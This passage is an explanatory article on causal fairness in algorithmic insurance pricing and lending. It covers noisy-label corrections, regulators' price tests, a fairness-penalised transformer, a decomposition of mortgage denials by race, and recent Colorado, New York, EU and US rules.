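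It fails if unrecorded motivation raises both experience and pay, as in the earlier example where the slope in the data was 3.5 instead of 3. The discrimination-free price then uses 3.5 as the weight on experience. This still removes proxy use, because the insurer isn't using experience to guess anyone's sex, but the insurer can't claim that the weight is a causal effect.

Interactions can also leave the insurer short of money. For example, if the outcome is 30 + 3M + 2AM, the price is 30 + 4M, which averages 34, while the outcome averages 35. The insurer would have to raise every price or choose different weights.

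### Pricing with noisy sensitive data

Zhang and colleagues adapt this price for insurers that can't hold data on A themselves. The insurer sends customers' features and claims to a trusted third party, which holds a noisy version of A. The third party fits a separate model for each group and returns the prices. The labels might be randomised to protect privacy, so that each is correct with probability π and nobody can be sure of any one person's group.

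A regression that ignores errors in the labels does not fully remove the proxy effect. If a tenth of the labels in the pay company are wrong, a linear regression on experience and the labels estimates the slope on experience as 3.5 instead of 3, which leaves more than half of that effect in place.

Zhang and colleagues correct for this by reweighting. With π = 0.9 and two groups, the model for A = 1 counts each person labelled 1 as 1.125 people and each person labelled 0 as −0.125 people. On average, someone whose true A is 0 then counts for 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, and someone whose true A is 1 counts for 1.

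The weights grow as the labels get worse. At π = 0.7 they are 1.75 and −0.75, so chance differences between people affect the estimates much more. In a simulation with 5,000 customers, the estimates lost little accuracy when π fell from 0.9 to 0.8, but much more when it fell to 0.7.

If nobody knows π, the third party can estimate it by checking how often the labels are right for customers whose other features leave no doubt about their group. Guessing too low causes a larger error than guessing too high. With a true π of 0.9, a real pay gap of 10 appears as 8 between the labelled groups. Correcting it with π = 0.85 gives 11.4, and with π = 0.95 it gives 8.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the high side. But when they estimated π on 1,338 American health insurance records, with sex as A, the estimate was too low at all three noise levels they tried.

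Erring on the high side undercorrects for the wrong labels, so experience still serves partly as a proxy. Their tests measure how accurately the method predicts claims, not how much discrimination remains in the prices.

The method also requires the errors in the labels to be independent of customers' features and claims. Randomised labels meet this condition by design, but race inferred from names and addresses probably doesn't. The guesses will be less accurate in some neighbourhoods than in others, and the neighbourhood may also affect the premium.

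### Testing quoted prices

A regulator who can't inspect an insurer's model can still collect quotes and test them. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examines two such tests. To test for conditional demographic parity, the regulator regresses the price on A and a list of legitimate rating factors, then checks whether the coefficient on A is close to zero. To test for proxy discrimination, the regulator checks whether the coefficient on a suspect factor shifts when A is added to the regression, a method that builds on Pope and Sydnor's work.

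Here is how both tests come out in the pay company, with experience as the rating factor:

| Price | Coefficient on A | Slope on M without A | Slope on M with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 3M + 4A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 31 + 4M (A deleted) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 + 3M (discrimination-free) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 + 3U (counterfactually fair) | −6 | 1.5 | 3 |

The unaware price passes both tests, although it uses experience as a proxy for A, because it depends only on M and adding A to the auditor's regression changes nothing. To detect the proxy, the auditor needs actual outcomes instead of prices. When A is added to a regression of actual pay, the slope on M falls from 4 to 3. The US Federal Trade Commission used actual outcomes, in the form of claims costs, when it studied credit-based insurance scores in 2007. The counterfactually fair price fails both tests. An auditor who did not accept experience as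 a legitimate factor would compare the groups' overall averages instead, and only the counterfactually fair price would pass.

Huang and Hooker's main point is that the usual standard errors are wrong for these tests. The usual formula assumes that prices contain random noise, but a pricing algorithm gives the same profile the same price every time. For the parity test, the correct standard error ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual one, depending on the insurer. For the proxy test, it was 92% smaller on average, because the usual method treats the two regressions as independent even though they use the same prices.

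They applied the tests to quotes ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit. After adjusting for a state measure of local risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, every insurer charged more in zip codes where most residents were not white. The difference ranged from $34 to $158 a year. In the proxy test, the coefficient on local risk shifted significantly for all 34 insurers under the corrected formula, but for none under the usual one. For 16 of them, the shift also exceeded 10%, the threshold Huang and Hooker had set for flagging an insurer.

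The parity test required each insurer to show that its gap was small, rather than presuming it fair until the data proved otherwise. An insurer passed only if its 90% confidence interval lay within $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and within a price ratio of 0.8 to 1.25. If the interval was too wide to tell, the result would be "insufficient information". All 34 insurers failed, but by the published intervals 17 would have passed on the ratio alone, so the result depends heavily on the choice of tolerance.

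The results are weak evidence about any single insurer. The regressions explained only 44% of the variation in prices on average, and the industry disputes that the state's figures reflect each insurer's own risks. Because the driver was the same in every neighbourhood, the price gaps are between neighbourhoods and don't measure differences by individual customers' race.

### A transformer for business insurance

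*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* builds fairness into the pricing model. A transformer is a neural network whose attention weights determine how strongly each input affects the processing of the others. During training, the method changes the sensitive feature while holding all others fixed, and penalises any resulting change in the attention weights that involve the sensitive feature.

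The main regression test used 235,636 business liability policies with 581 features. The sensitive feature was the business's credit score, in seven categories. Fewer than 1% of the policies had a claim, and the average claim cost per policy was about $218. On test data, changing the credit score shifted predictions by an average of 92.76 without the penalty and 0.00 with it. The penalty raised the mean absolute error only from 396 to 399.

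This result is narrower than the term "counterfactual fairness" suggests, because the method holds fixed the features that the credit score influences and so removes only the direct effect. A model that leaves out the credit score would also get 0.00 by this measure, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The measured gap in average predictions between credit-score groups fell from 114 but was still 59.

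The credit score remains an input when the insurer makes predictions. But if changing the score has no effect on the price, the insurer could enter the same one for every business.

### Direct and indirect effects in mortgage lending

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, studied 89,465 applications for home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. He treated finances as the mediators and estimated the direct effect of race by comparing the denial rates that Black and white applicants would have if both groups' finances followed the distribution for white applicants in similar neighbourhoods.

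| Effect of race on denial | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – through debt relative to income | 2.4 | |
| – through credit score | 1.6 | |
| – through income | 1.4 | |
| – through loan relative to property value | 0.7 | |

If these figures are right, about three quarters of the gap would remain even if a lender removed all direct discrimination. SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction among a model's inputs, attributed only 0.8 points to race because it assigns the rest to the financial features.

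Rajamanickam calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, which seems too confident. The records contain no credit scores, so he inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for denial for rejected ones. If a lender unfairly turned down a Black applicant and gave credit history as the reason, he would infer a low credit score and count the denial as an indirect effect.

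Hidden causes are another problem. Rajamanickam's diagram allows unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth, to affect both finances and denials, and he argues that his method can cope with them. But his proof treats the association between finances and denials as causal, which seems to require that no such factors exist. In the pay company, suppose managers also reward U directly, so that

Y = 30 + 3M + 4A + U.

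Because U = M − 2A, a regression on M and A gives 30 + 4M + 2A. The estimated direct effect is therefore 2 instead of 4, and the estimated indirect effect is 8 instead of 6. If managers penalised U instead of rewarding it, the estimated direct effect would be too high.

A hidden common cause of race and denial could also explain the direct effect. Rajamanickam calculates that it would have to raise the probability of each by a factor of 1.68. The same formula gives only about 1.1 for the lower end of the interval, so even a weak hidden cause could make the direct effect statistically insignificant.

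### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

Colorado's law against unfair discrimination in insurance, SB 21-169, covers insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data. The state's governance rules first applied to life insurers. According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), they have also covered car and health insurers since October 2025.

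Colorado has been slower to adopt the statistical tests. The Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* set out tests for life insurance. Insurers would estimate customers' race from their names and addresses, then regress approvals and premiums on race, optionally with a few permitted control variables. An insurer would fail if a statistically significant difference exceeded 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium. In a further test, insurers would check whether the coefficients on non-traditional variables change when race is added to the regression.

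As of June 2026, Colorado had not adopted any such tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the state reissued a bulletin that month excusing life, car and health insurers from describing their testing until the state adopts tests.

The draft's tests are statistical, so any causal target is a matter of interpretation. The premium test comes closest to forbidding a direct effect of race when it includes control variables, and to demographic parity when it doesn't. Like the discrimination-free price, the test for shifting coefficients aims to stop a variable from acting as a proxy for race. But as the pay example showed, this test can miss an unaware model when it uses premiums instead of claims.

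New York's guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of 2024, was proposed in January 2024. The proposal called on insurers to find variables that "cause differences in outcomes for protected classes" and to show that their data do not serve as unlawful proxies. It also listed measures such as ratios of approval rates, and Huang and Hooker note that it left insurers to decide whether to adjust these measures for legitimate risk factors. The proposal doesn't seem to correspond to a single causal target, despite the word "cause". Its treatment of proxies seems closest to the discrimination-free price, while an unadjusted ratio seems closest to demographic parity.

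### Sensitive data under EU law

In the EU, data on race, religion and health belong to special categories that companies may process only on limited grounds, which makes it hard to correct a model for the influence of race. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act contained an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which a later regulation has replaced and extended. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies the later regulation as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026.

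The new Article 4a allows companies to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only on an exceptional basis, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments are already in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but they postpone the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Rajamanickam notes that the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk.

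Article 4a governs access to data and doesn't appear to set a causal target. It seems to fit methods that need A only in training, such as the discrimination-free price. A lender using 30 + 3U would have to process every applicant's race for as long as it used the model, which is hard to describe as exceptional. This is an interpretation, and a regulator might accept such use as part of correcting bias.

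Sex and age are not special categories, so Article 4a neither restricts nor permits their use. A European insurer that knows its customers' sex can use it to fit a discrimination-free price, but the Gender Directive would still stop it from charging 30 + 3U.

### Disparate impact in US lending

American lenders have had to consider both disparate treatment and disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Rajamanickam matches his direct effect to disparate treatment and his indirect effect to disparate impact. One month after his paper, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the Act's rules, abandoned disparate impact.

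The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule on Regulation B was published on 22 April 2026, with an effective date of 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The rule deletes the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. The Bureau reasoned that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the "effects-based language" found in other statutes, as quoted in Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision. It now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

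The closest causal target is arguably a direct effect of zero, though the match is loose. Even the unaware rule 31 + 4M meets it. Conversely, a statistical estimate like Rajamanickam's 1.9 points might not persuade the Bureau, because it isn't direct evidence of intent.

Mortgage lenders still have to consider indirect effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate impact remains a basis for claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Where disparate impact still applies, the fairness target is probably closer to forbidding indirect effects through features the lender can't justify as necessary.

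The federal rule may not last. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn parts of it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

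In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That objection is strong against a formula like 30 + 3M − 6A, which gives two applicants with the same record different results because of their race. It is weaker against 32 + 3M. Race was used to estimate that formula's weight on experience, but applicants with the same record get the same result.
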